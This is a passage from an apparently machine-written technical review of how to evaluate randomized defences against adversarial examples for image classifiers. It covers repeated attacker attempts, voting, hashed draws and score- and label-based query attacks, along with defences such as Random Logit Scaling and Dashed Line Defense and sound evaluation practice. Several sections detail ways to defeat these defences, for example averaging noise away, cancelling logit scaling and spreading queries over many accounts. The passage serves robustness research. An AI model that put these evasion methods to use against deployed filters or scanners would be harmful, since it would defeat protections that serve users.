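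Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M attempts requires at least M runs per input. With fewer runs, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate overestimates robustness on average. When they attacked DiffPure with a budget of 8/255, it misclassified 46.3% of images on some runs but not others. A one-run test overestimated its robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points.

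Kassis and colleagues counted the errors on DiffPure in two ways, using the same type of attack and ten runs per image. The attack failed on 17.2% of images when a single wrong run counted as a success for the attacker, and on 39.5% when the system returned the majority label of the ten runs. This difference overstates how much voting helps against a persistent attacker, who got ten answers from the random rule but only one from the vote. The vote also used fresh noise, so the attacker could resubmit the image to it.

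Voting did not protect DiffPure against another attack by Kassis and colleagues, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even with a vote over 128 runs. This attack made smoother changes across neighbouring pixels and limited them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel.

### Expected error or at least one error?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with many independent attempts has an easier task. They reply that they study expected accuracy, which describes the probability of error on one attempt and the system's long-run average performance. This is a reasonable defence of their theorems, but it doesn't make expected accuracy the right measure for every system.

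The two measures can rank two filters in opposite orders. Suppose a spammer writes one message and sends it to 1,000 people. A fixed filter lets through 2% of the messages spammers write, and it delivers either every copy of a message or none. A random filter lets each copy of any message through with probability 1%.

| | Fixed filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies delivered | 20 | 10 |
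| Probability that at least one copy arrives | 2% | over 99.9% |

A seller of fake medicine profits from each copy delivered, so the average number delivered matters most, and the random filter is the better defence. A phisher who needs one employee's password mainly needs at least one copy to get through, so the fixed filter is a much better defence.

Expected error suits systems where each error does about the same harm, such as sorting a large photo archive or filtering bulk advertising. The probability of at least one error suits systems where the first error does most of the damage, such as logins and malware scanners. When the attacker gets only one attempt, the two measures are the same.

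Kassis and colleagues argue that a few fragile images can dominate an average, which makes it unreliable for deciding whether to deploy a defence. But if each image arrives once, ten images that fail half the time cause as many errors on average as five that always fail. Their objection matters when an attacker can choose which images to submit or submit the same one repeatedly.

### Limiting attempts and blocking attackers

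The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts, but this is useful only if the probability of error, q, is already low. By the formula, ten attempts at q = 0.01 give the attacker a 9.6% chance of success, but even three attempts at q = 0.2 give a 49% chance.

If a correct answer exposes the attack, the system can block the sender after one failure. For example, a malware scanner that recognizes a malicious file can suspend the account that uploaded it. The attacker then gets only one try per account, so adversarial risk is again the right measure of success. A random rule can also reveal attacks that a fixed rule would miss. If a file fools three of five members, a majority vote never catches it, while the random rule catches it on the first attempt with probability 0.4.

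Blocking also affects honest users. If a face scanner wrongly rejects 2% of genuine logins, blocking after one rejection locks out the user in one genuine login in 50. Allowing three tries reduces this to about one in 125,000 if the errors are independent, but it also gives the attacker three tries. If a fixed scanner rejects a genuine user because of a poor reference photo, more tries may not help that user.

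Attackers can also open more accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) report in *ADS-C* that attackers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy Anthropic's Claude model. At three attempts per account, that would allow 72,000 attempts, and even an error probability of 0.0001 per attempt would give the attacker a success rate above 99.9%. Limiting attempts is especially hard for spam, phishing and abusive images because, as Kassis and colleagues point out, many of the filters for them keep no record of earlier attempts.

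With some systems, the defender cannot tell from the answer that an attack has failed, because nothing looks wrong when a classifier labels an altered photo of a cat "cat". The defender can instead look for suspiciously similar queries. The system in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) cancels an account as soon as it detects a series of queries that looks like an attack. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains that this system compares each query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. Later systems such as Blacklight compare queries from all accounts and reject any that are too similar.

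These systems mainly target attackers who query the model to learn about it, but the systems can also catch exact repeats of a query. Checking each account separately fails against an attacker with several accounts, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes. Systems that look for similar queries may also flag harmless ones, such as successive stills from a security camera.

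### Fixing the draw for each input

A designer can make exact repeats useless by hashing the input together with a secret key and using the result to select a member. The same input then always gets the same member, and an attacker without the key can't work out which one.

But a tiny change to the input gives the attacker another random draw, because it produces an unrelated hash while usually leaving each classifier's answer the same. If an altered image already fools two of five members, changing one pixel value by a single step will almost always leave both fooled, but the hash will select a member again. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the attacker has thousands of nearly identical images to try. At q = 0.1, fifty of them are enough for a 99.5% chance of success.

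In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) allow the attacker only one attempt per starting image when they measure success. Changing a few pixels of a successful adversarial example is very likely to produce another, and they don't want to count both. This rule is sensible for measuring expected error, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow it.

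Calculating the seed from a rounded version of the image reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If the system rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels, each covering 16 steps, most one-step changes leave the seed unchanged. But about one value in eight lies next to the edge of its level, so an attacker can still find a few hundred one-step changes to a CIFAR-10 image that each give a fresh draw.

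A more elaborate version can provide a guarantee for two-class problems in which the classes are clearly separated, according to a theorem restated in *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020). This defence secretly divides the input space into random regions and builds a new classifier from the original one. The new classifier's ordinary error is at most twice the original's, and it resists attackers who can make only a limited number of queries. Secret randomness can therefore help without being redrawn for each query, but the theorem doesn't cover attackers who can make more queries.

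Fixing the draw also makes the wrong answers permanent. Ullah and Khojasteh discuss this cost for ADS-C, a defence against copying a classifier rather than against adversarial examples. ADS-C distorts the probabilities a classifier returns so that a model trained on them learns less. The standard version never changes the top label. An optional version applies the full distortion to a random 10% of inputs, which changes some top labels. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.4 percentage points at the strongest setting in the main tests. A fixed seed determines which inputs are affected, so repeating a query reveals nothing new but also returns the same wrong answer.

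Ullah and Khojasteh consider this arguably better than inconsistent answers, and note that an attacker would need the original classifier to identify the wrong answers. That reasoning does not apply to adversarial examples. A spammer learns that a message got through when someone replies to it. With a fixed draw, the spammer can then reuse that message or sell it to others, and it will work every time until the defender changes the key or the model. With a fresh draw for each message, each attempt would succeed only with probability q.

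Using one secretly chosen member for all inputs stops an attacker from getting a new draw on each attempt, but it helps an attacker who tries different changes. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and each of five changes fools a different member and no others. An attacker who tries the five changes in turn is certain to succeed by the fifth attempt, even without knowing which member was chosen. If the system instead draws a new member for each attempt, the attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding within five attempts.

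## Testing against attackers who see only the outputs

An attacker can also use repeated queries to learn about a model. Someone without access to its internals cannot compute gradients, but can change an input slightly, submit it and see how the output changes. Random outputs make the effect of each change harder to measure, but they usually protect the model only by increasing the number of queries an attacker needs.

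### Comparing outputs for similar inputs

Score-based attacks use the scores or probabilities that a system returns. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and succeeds once the margin falls below zero. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe two common ways to reduce it:

- **Random search:** make a random change to the input and keep it if the margin falls. Square Attack, which alters square patches of an image, works this way.
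- **Gradient estimation:** add a small random change μu, divide the resulting change in the margin by μ, and multiply by u. The average over many random directions u approximates the gradient.

These attacks can be fast. Against an undefended ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on every image, after 115 queries on average.

Both methods compare two outputs that differ only a little, so a little noise can hide the difference. The defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds fresh noise to the input on every query. The two outputs then differ even when the attacker's change had no effect, and gradient estimation magnifies the error by dividing it by μ. But the noise has to be small because it also causes mistakes for ordinary users.

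Suppose a change lowers the margin from 0.80 to 0.79, and each answer carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the real improvement. An attacker who compares one answer for each input will recognize the improvement only 56% of the time.

### Averaging the noise away

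The average of k independent answers has a standard deviation √k times smaller than that of one answer. In the example, averaging has this effect:

| Answers averaged per input | Queries per comparison | Probability of recognizing the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 25 | 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 200 | 92% |
| 400 | 800 | 99.8% |

The attacker needs four times as many queries to halve the noise. Larger changes to the input can reduce the number of queries needed. If a step twice as large lowers the margin by 0.02 instead of 0.01, averaging 25 answers is as reliable as averaging 100 was with the smaller step.

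*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that, with noisy inputs and enough averaging, these estimates approach the gradient of the model's average output under noise rather than the original model's gradient. This hardly hinders the attacker, because the average output describes how the defended system behaves, and that is the system the attacker wants to fool.

### What repeated labels reveal

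If a system returns only labels, the voting rule determines what an attacker can learn by submitting the same input repeatedly. A fixed majority rule returns the same label every time, so repeating the query reveals nothing new. Under the random member rule, the attacker can gradually estimate each label's share of the votes from how often it is returned.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of repeats that is always sufficient. To estimate a share to within t, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, the attacker needs

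n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 740 queries. It is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385.

The attacker often needs far fewer repeats. Suppose five equally weighted members all label an input correctly, and a change fools one of them. The correct label's share falls from 1 to 0.8, so the attacker has a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer within 14 repeats, and seeing one shows that the change is working. Under the fixed majority rule, the output stays the same until the change fools a third member.

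A fixed rule loses this advantage if the system publishes its vote shares, because one query then reveals them exactly.

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that recovers vote counts from PATE, a method that trains each ensemble member on a separate part of a private data set. PATE adds random noise to the counts and returns only the winning label, which limits what anyone can learn about the people in the training data. The researchers simulated up to 10,000 repeats of a query to ensembles of 250 members, then searched for the vote counts that best explained how often each label was returned. They often miscounted only about 3% of the votes. Without the noise, the repeats would have revealed only the winning label. More noise helped the attack because the losing labels appeared more often.

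Vote counts can themselves reveal sensitive information. In another test, Wang, Schuster and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict income without using education data. They guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than three-quarters of the members agreed. On a test set where half the people had a PhD, this guess was right 75% of the time.

PATE could store its answers and return the same one whenever an input is repeated, but an attacker could get around this by changing the input very slightly, as with a hashed draw.

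A fixed vote can also hide its individual members. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) considers M members generated independently from secret random bits. For a query fixed in advance, the probability that leaving out a given member would change the vote is at most

4N √[(1 − r) / (2πMr)] × 2^(−M(1 − H(r))),

where N is the number of classes, r is a threshold below 1/3 and H is the binary entropy function. With ten classes, 100 members and r = 1/4, this is about six in a million, so the answer almost never depends on any one member. But an attacker doesn't have to learn about individual members if they can find an input that fools the vote.

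### Attacks that need only labels

The HopSkipJump attack finds adversarial inputs from labels alone. It starts with a misclassified image and uses binary search to find the decision boundary between that image and the original. It then uses the labels of random nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and repeats the process to get closer to the original.

Random labels disrupt this attack because one wrong answer can send the binary search to the wrong place. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly changed 5% of the labels returned by a classifier of handwritten digits. The typical distance from the original to the boundary point that HopSkipJump found rose from 0.006 to 0.022 on their scale. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label reduced the distance to 0.007, but with 10% of labels changed it was still 0.013.

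The paper's attack, PopSkipJump, estimates the noise as it runs and makes more queries where needed. It kept the distance at 0.006 in both cases, with less than half the queries of the three-repeat version.

Under the formula for estimating the boundary's direction, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as without noise if the boundary is sharp and each label is wrong with probability ε. This is 1.2 times as many at an error rate of 5% and 25 times as many at 40%.

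Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested input noise, random cropping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Against these defences, PopSkipJump found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on undefended networks, so the researchers concluded that the defences add almost no robustness. Their conclusion holds for the distance to the boundary, but an attack could take a million queries at high noise levels, so the defences might still work against an attacker with a tight query limit.

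### Random Logit Scaling

A defence can randomize a network's scores without changing its decision. Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling (RLS), which multiplies all of the network's raw scores, called logits, by one random positive number. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the apparent confidence does. If the top label is twice as probable as the runner-up, a factor of 0.5 makes it about 1.4 times as probable and a factor of 10 makes it 1,024 times as probable.

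They compared RLS against adding noise to the input, the output scores or the network's internal features. Square Attack could change each pixel by up to 5% of its range and averaged k answers at every step. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, smaller | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
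| Input noise, larger | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| RLS, factors 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| RLS, factors 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

At k = 10, averaging raised the attack's success rate to roughly 80% against input noise and 70% against output and feature noise, but only to 42.5% against the wider version of RLS. At k = 25, the attack succeeded against that version on three-quarters of the images. The successful attacks took 889 queries on average, about eight times as many as with no defence.

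Part of the rise from k = 1 to k = 10 comes from extra queries rather than averaging. The attack had up to 1,000 steps in each of the first three columns, so it could make ten times as many queries at k = 10 as at k = 1. In a separate test with up to 10,000 queries and no averaging, it succeeded 89.8% of the time against the smaller input noise, more often than with k = 10. Too much averaging can also weaken the attack. With a limit of 10,000 queries, k = 100 leaves only about 100 steps, which probably explains why success against noise fell in the last column.

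In the 2026 tests, 10,000 queries were enough to defeat output noise on more than 80% of images, which also contradicts the most optimistic theory. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) measures protection by the ratio of queries needed with and without noise, and suggests that noise could raise the number needed to 10¹⁵ or more.

RLS may be weaker than even the last columns imply, because attackers can cancel out the random factor, which works better than averaging. In the paper's threat model, the attacker receives the scaled logits. Multiplying them all by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so with three or more classes, an attacker can divide the gap between the top two logits by the spread of all the logits to get a noise-free measure of progress from a single query. If the system returned only rounded probabilities, large factors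 would destroy most of this information, since the probability of every label except the top one would round to zero.

### Fixed distortions instead of noise

Averaging removes random variation, but it can't remove a distortion that is the same every time. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), is based on this idea. For each input, it alters the probabilities so that the top label stays the same but the gradient an attacker would infer points away from the true one. This adds about 15% to the running time.

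The experiment compared GCD with RLS and with AAA, an earlier deterministic defence that bends the scores into a wave so that an attacker's progress often looks like a setback. It used 1,000 ImageNet images, a vision transformer and two versions of Square Attack. One version averaged ten answers per step. The other, Pendulum, switched between lowering and raising the apparent margin whenever it had made no progress for ten steps.

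| Defence | Averaging succeeds | Pendulum succeeds | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

GCD has the best worst-case result in the table, but its lead is doubtful. In the main tests, the ordinary Square Attack with a limit on the change to each pixel beat GCD on 33.8% of images, more often than either adaptive version did. If the adaptive tests used the same limit, GCD's lead over RLS shrinks from six points to about two. Averaging is also a poor attack on a deterministic defence, since nine of every ten queries return an answer the attacker already has.

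The table also shows little about an attacker who can make more than the stated limit of 1,000 queries per image. That limit allows only about 100 steps if the attacker averages ten answers at each step. The attacks that beat RLS on most CIFAR-10 images averaged more answers and had a limit of 10,000 queries.

GCD also distorts the probabilities more than the other defences. The absolute changes across all classes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for RLS. A total of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability between labels. Someone who relies on the confidence scores might find this much distortion unacceptable even though the label is correct.

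### Why Dashed Line Defense is not random

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, considered a random version of their defence and rejected it. Dashed Line Defense (DLD) divides the possible margins into intervals and reports a false margin on one of two branches. On the upper branch, the reported margin falls as the true one falls. On the lower branch, it rises. With their main settings, an interval from 0 to 6 includes these values:

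| True margin | Upper branch | Lower branch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

An attacker who sees a margin of 0.6 when the true margin is 4 gets stuck. Reducing the true margin to 3 raises the margin the attacker sees to either 3.9 or 0.9, so the change looks like a step in the wrong direction.

The deterministic version uses the exact margin to choose the branch, alternating between branches in narrow bands. The random version chooses the upper branch with probability p on each query. Fu and colleagues explain that an attacker can defeat the random version by repeating a query until both values appear. The larger value always comes from the upper branch, so the attacker can try to lower that one. With these settings, the difference between the two values equals the true margin's distance from the bottom of its interval (4.6 − 0.6 = 4).

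They give the expected number of queries needed to see both values as 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5 when p is one half. A simple waiting-time calculation gives a lower figure:

1. The first query always shows one of the two values.
2. With probability p it is the upper value, and the lower one then takes 1/(1 − p) more queries on average.
3. With probability 1 − p it is the lower value, and the upper one then takes 1/p more.
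4. The total is 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p, which simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

For p = 1/2, the attacker needs 3 queries on average to see both outputs, because each query after the first has a one-half chance of returning the other output. The published formula is too high by 2 for every p. Correcting it strengthens the case against random voting, since the attack takes fewer queries than the formula implies.

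Their experiments do not show this weakness. They ran four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 2,500 queries each. The table gives the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50, under attack.

| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Random DLD | Deterministic DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| Accept worse results half the time | 36.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
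| Accept worse results less often over time | 58.1% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The two versions look equally good because none of the tactics repeats a query. The worst result for deterministic DLD, 60.9%, also comes from an attack that left even the undefended network 58.1% accurate, so a better attack could probably do much more damage. For example, an attacker could submit slight variations of an image until the margin crosses into a neighbouring band, which would expose both branches of the deterministic version too.

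### Does a higher query bill protect a real service?

Many online services charge for queries or limit them, so making an attack need more queries has some value. At a tenth of a cent per query, the 115 queries for an undefended CIFAR-10 network would cost about 12 cents, and the 889 for the wider version of RLS would cost about 89 cents. Neither cost would deter someone who expects to make money from the attack. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the same attacks would take two days and nine days. The added delay is more useful than the added cost, although an attacker could shorten it by using extra accounts. Dashtbani and colleagues add that repeated queries make an attack easier to detect.

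An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties by copying the model. They train a substitute on the system's answers or on similar data, attack it offline as often as they like, and submit only the finished adversarial example. Random answers make the training data noisier, but training on many examples averages out much of the noise. Copying is most practical for small classifiers such as spam filters, and much harder for large models. The attack may not transfer from the copy to the original, but if it does, the noise that slowed the search no longer helps the defender.

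A simpler option for a service that doesn't need to publish scores is to return only the label from a fixed rule. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, attacks that use only labels typically need thousands of queries, while score-based ones can succeed with dozens. Hiding the scores doesn't reduce accuracy, and because the rule is fixed, an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

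## Running and reporting an evaluation

Several random defences that seemed to resist attack lost most or all of their accuracy when other researchers attacked them properly. Randomness can make an attack fail in ways that look like robustness. An evaluation that guards against this has six steps:

1. State what the attacker knows, how much they may change an input and how many attempts they get.
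2. Fix the decision rule, including how many runs each answer combines.
3. Attack the members separately, then together.
4. Increase the number of draws and steps until accuracy stops falling.
5. Save the altered inputs and test them on fresh draws.
6. Report accuracy for single queries, repeated queries and votes, with margins of error.

### Describing the attacker and the rule

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say an evaluator should state what the attacker knows of the network's design, weights and training, what the system returns to a query, and whether the attacker knows the random draws or only their probabilities. A complete claim might be 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 of its range. For a random classifier, the evaluator should also report the number of attempts, because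 by the repeated-attempt formula even one more can change which classifier looks more robust. Athalye and colleagues advise against limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The decision rule matters just as much, because a system that answers from one run and a system that votes over 50 runs are different classifiers, even if they use the same network. The method of combining runs can matter too. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) got better results by averaging the runs' probabilities than by taking a majority vote.

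Accuracy on randomly corrupted test images is weak evidence of robustness to attack, so it can't replace testing with an attack. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that noise makes its classifier more robust to "random adversarial attacks", but these corrupt the images at random instead of searching for the most harmful change. Near a flat boundary in d dimensions, a random change typically moves the input only about 1/√d as far towards the boundary as the worst change of the same length. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, that is about 1/55. Robustness to random corruption is still worth measuring because cameras produce noise.

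### Checking the attack with the randomness switched off

Before attacking the random system, an evaluator should fix one draw and attack the resulting deterministic classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an attack that fails even then is probably not working correctly. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and watch how the success rate changes. The evaluator can also test a deterministic version of the whole defence, as Lucas and colleagues did, to see whether the randomness contributes anything.

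In an ensemble, fixing the random draw means attacking a single member. The evaluator then attacks the members together, preferably using loss averaging, ARC and the Lattice Climber, because none of these attacks is always the strongest.

The reported accuracy should use the most successful attack on each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 0%. With a random classifier, the evaluator should use one set of random draws to choose the altered image that fools the classifier most often, and a separate set to score it. Otherwise, the choice will favour altered images that fooled the classifier partly by chance.

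Athalye and colleagues also give five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- Attacks with one step do better than attacks with many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- The attack doesn't always succeed when the budget is unlimited.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Increasing the budget doesn't increase the success rate.

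Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the list as sufficient, even though some faulty evaluations pass it. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might not cover every case.

### Why too few draws make a defence look strong

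An attacker computes a change using one set of random draws, and the system then answers using another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain how this mismatch protects a classifier. Suppose there are two classes, and the version of the network that answers has a straight boundary at distance d from the input. If the attacker's change points at an angle α away from the shortest route to that boundary, it causes an error only if it is longer than

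d / cos α.

At 90 degrees or more, no change in that direction works, however long it is.

For example, suppose the noise in a single gradient is three times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, which is nearly true of noise in many dimensions. Also suppose the system averages so many runs that its own boundary hardly varies, and d is 1.

| Draws the attacker averages | Angle from the best direction | Change needed |
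|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72° | 3.16 |
| 10 | 43° | 1.38 |
| 100 | 17° | 1.04 |

With a budget of 1.5, the defence would withstand an attack that uses one draw but fail against one that averages ten draws. The classifier is the same in both tests, so it appears robust in the first only because the attack is weak.

If the system answers from a single run, the attacker cannot predict that run's boundary, so some of the mismatch remains no matter how many draws they average. This part of the protection is real, but it weakens with each further attempt the attacker makes.

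Däubener and Fischer tested several kinds of random network on small images of clothing and on CIFAR-10. In every case, accuracy under attack fell as the attacker averaged more draws. Most of these attacks took only one step, and attacks with many steps need fewer draws per step.

### Random transformations under stronger attacks

Random resizing is an example of a defence tested with too few draws. It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. The defence's designers attacked small fixed sets of these versions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called attacking many more "computationally impossible".

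Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had adapted to the chosen versions and worked poorly on others. They instead used expectation over transformation, sampling from the full range of versions. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as fooled only if all ten answers were wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that if a change consistently works on a moderate number of random choices, it often works on the rest, so a huge number of possibilities need not make the attack much harder.

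Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off some of a network's neurons at random, failed for a similar reason. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues used a many-step attack, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and fixed a numerical problem in the gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031.

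BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) lasted longer. Some of its transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient, so its designers trained small neural networks to imitate them and used those networks' gradients in their attack. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and showed that the imitations were poor. Cropping can move a pixel a long way across a 224-pixel image, but each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. The attack was stronger when it treated the transformations as doing nothing than when it used the imitations, and stronger still when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

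They then built the best version of the defence they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning their settings automatically. This version was 70.8% accurate on Imagenette under an attack that used ordinary loss averaging, and 6.3% accurate under their own attack.

| Defence and images | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
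| BaRT, Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned transformations, Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned transformations, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 29.9% |

The new attack averaged the networks' raw scores before computing the loss, gave more weight to gradients that carry over between draws, and used momentum to smooth its steps. All three parts mattered. With the usual loss and only the better form of momentum, accuracy fell to 23%, and without momentum it fell to 51%. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas 10 are often enough for an ordinary network. An evaluator who stopped at the customary 50 or 100 steps would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

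On CIFAR-10, the tuned transformations kept some robustness, but a deterministic network with adversarial training scored 45.3%. These comparisons are between whole defences, so they don't isolate the effect of randomness.

### Why RobustBench excludes random defences

*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, accepts only models whose calculations are fully deterministic. This restriction is meant to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without improving robustness. The paper acknowledges that the restriction may bias the ranking, and promises to lift the restriction once reliable standard tests for random models exist.

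The results of Sitawarin and colleagues support this decision. They tested their tuned defence on Imagenette with AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses. Under AutoAttack's mode for random models, which averages 20 draws, the defence was 88.6% accurate, barely below its 89.0% on unaltered images. Their own attack reduced its accuracy to 6.3%. A ranking based on AutoAttack's random mode would have put a nearly defenceless system far above adversarially trained networks.

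The ranking excludes random models because of a judgement about the tests, so a random model's absence is not evidence that it is weak. A designer can still submit a deterministic version, which is another reason to build one.

### Testing finished examples on fresh draws

AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops attacking an image after the classifier's first wrong answer. One wrong answer is enough against a deterministic classifier, but a random classifier may have been wrong only because of an unlucky draw.

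The same problem affects the count of successes. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted every image that the tuned defence misclassified at least once during AutoAttack's standard mode as a success, accuracy was 77.3%. When they tested the finished images on ten fresh random seeds, it was 85.5%. A white-box attacker searches offline and submits only the finished image to the real system, so misclassifications during the search don't affect that system.

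Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save the altered images from the attack, then test them in a separate stage with as many runs as they like. For one defence this took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation, so there is little reason to skip this step.

They used this method to measure how much the number of test runs affects the result. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy under attack in three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images. Each answer averages the scores from one or more runs.

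| Runs per answer | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 54.4% ± 5.4 |
| 30 | 55.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 57.8% ± 2.6 |
| 50 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 56.7% ± 1.7 |

With one run per answer, two trials of the same defence differ by ten percentage points. More runs per answer make the result much steadier. The means differ by only about three points, which could easily be due to chance with so few images.

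In a larger test with 510 images, Du and colleagues found that changing the number of runs can also raise or lower the average. DDPM in the table is a similar diffusion defence.

| Defence | Limit on the change | One run | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8/255 per pixel | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| DDPM | 8/255 per pixel | 41.6% | 35.5% |
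| DDPM | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 64.7% | 68.2% |

As with votes over random draws, the effect of extra runs depends on whether most runs are right. The per-pixel attacks made the average run wrong more than half the time, so extra runs mostly helped the attacker.

These results conflict with Däubener and Fischer's claim that the number of runs per answer does not affect robustness. In their own tests, the number usually made little difference, though one network's accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% with one run to 48.0% with 100. Their argument concerns an average in a nearly linear model, so it does not justify omitting the number of runs from a report.

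Re-testing can make a published attack look weaker. The paper on DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion defences, reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and tested the finished images on fresh draws, accuracy was 55.5% with one run per answer and 61.6% with 50. Some of the difference may come from the choice of images. Du and colleagues' own attack, which computes exact gradients by recalculating the intermediate steps instead of storing them, reduced accuracy to 42.8% with 50 runs per answer. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.6% against an attack using approximate gradients.

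### Which accuracies to report

A single figure for accuracy under attack hides differences that matter to users. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images and estimates how often one run then classifies each of them correctly. The answer is always for 30 images, 80% of the time for 20, 40% of the time for another 20, and never for the last 30. The same data give four quite different accounts of the system:

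| Measure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One run, one query | 54% |
| One run, right on all ten queries | 32% |
| Majority of 25 runs, one query | 53% |
| Majority of 25 runs, right on all ten queries | 50% |

Voting raises accuracy from 32% to 50% against an attacker with ten tries, but the single-query figures show no difference. The evaluator should report these figures beside the accuracy on unaltered images, measured with the same rules, because a defence that makes more mistakes on those images may not be worth using.

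Ideally, each figure comes from an attack designed for it. Sitawarin and colleagues note that an attacker who needs only one error in several tries would use a very different method from one who wants the highest average error. Reusing the same altered images for every row, as in this example, therefore tends to overstate accuracy in some rows.

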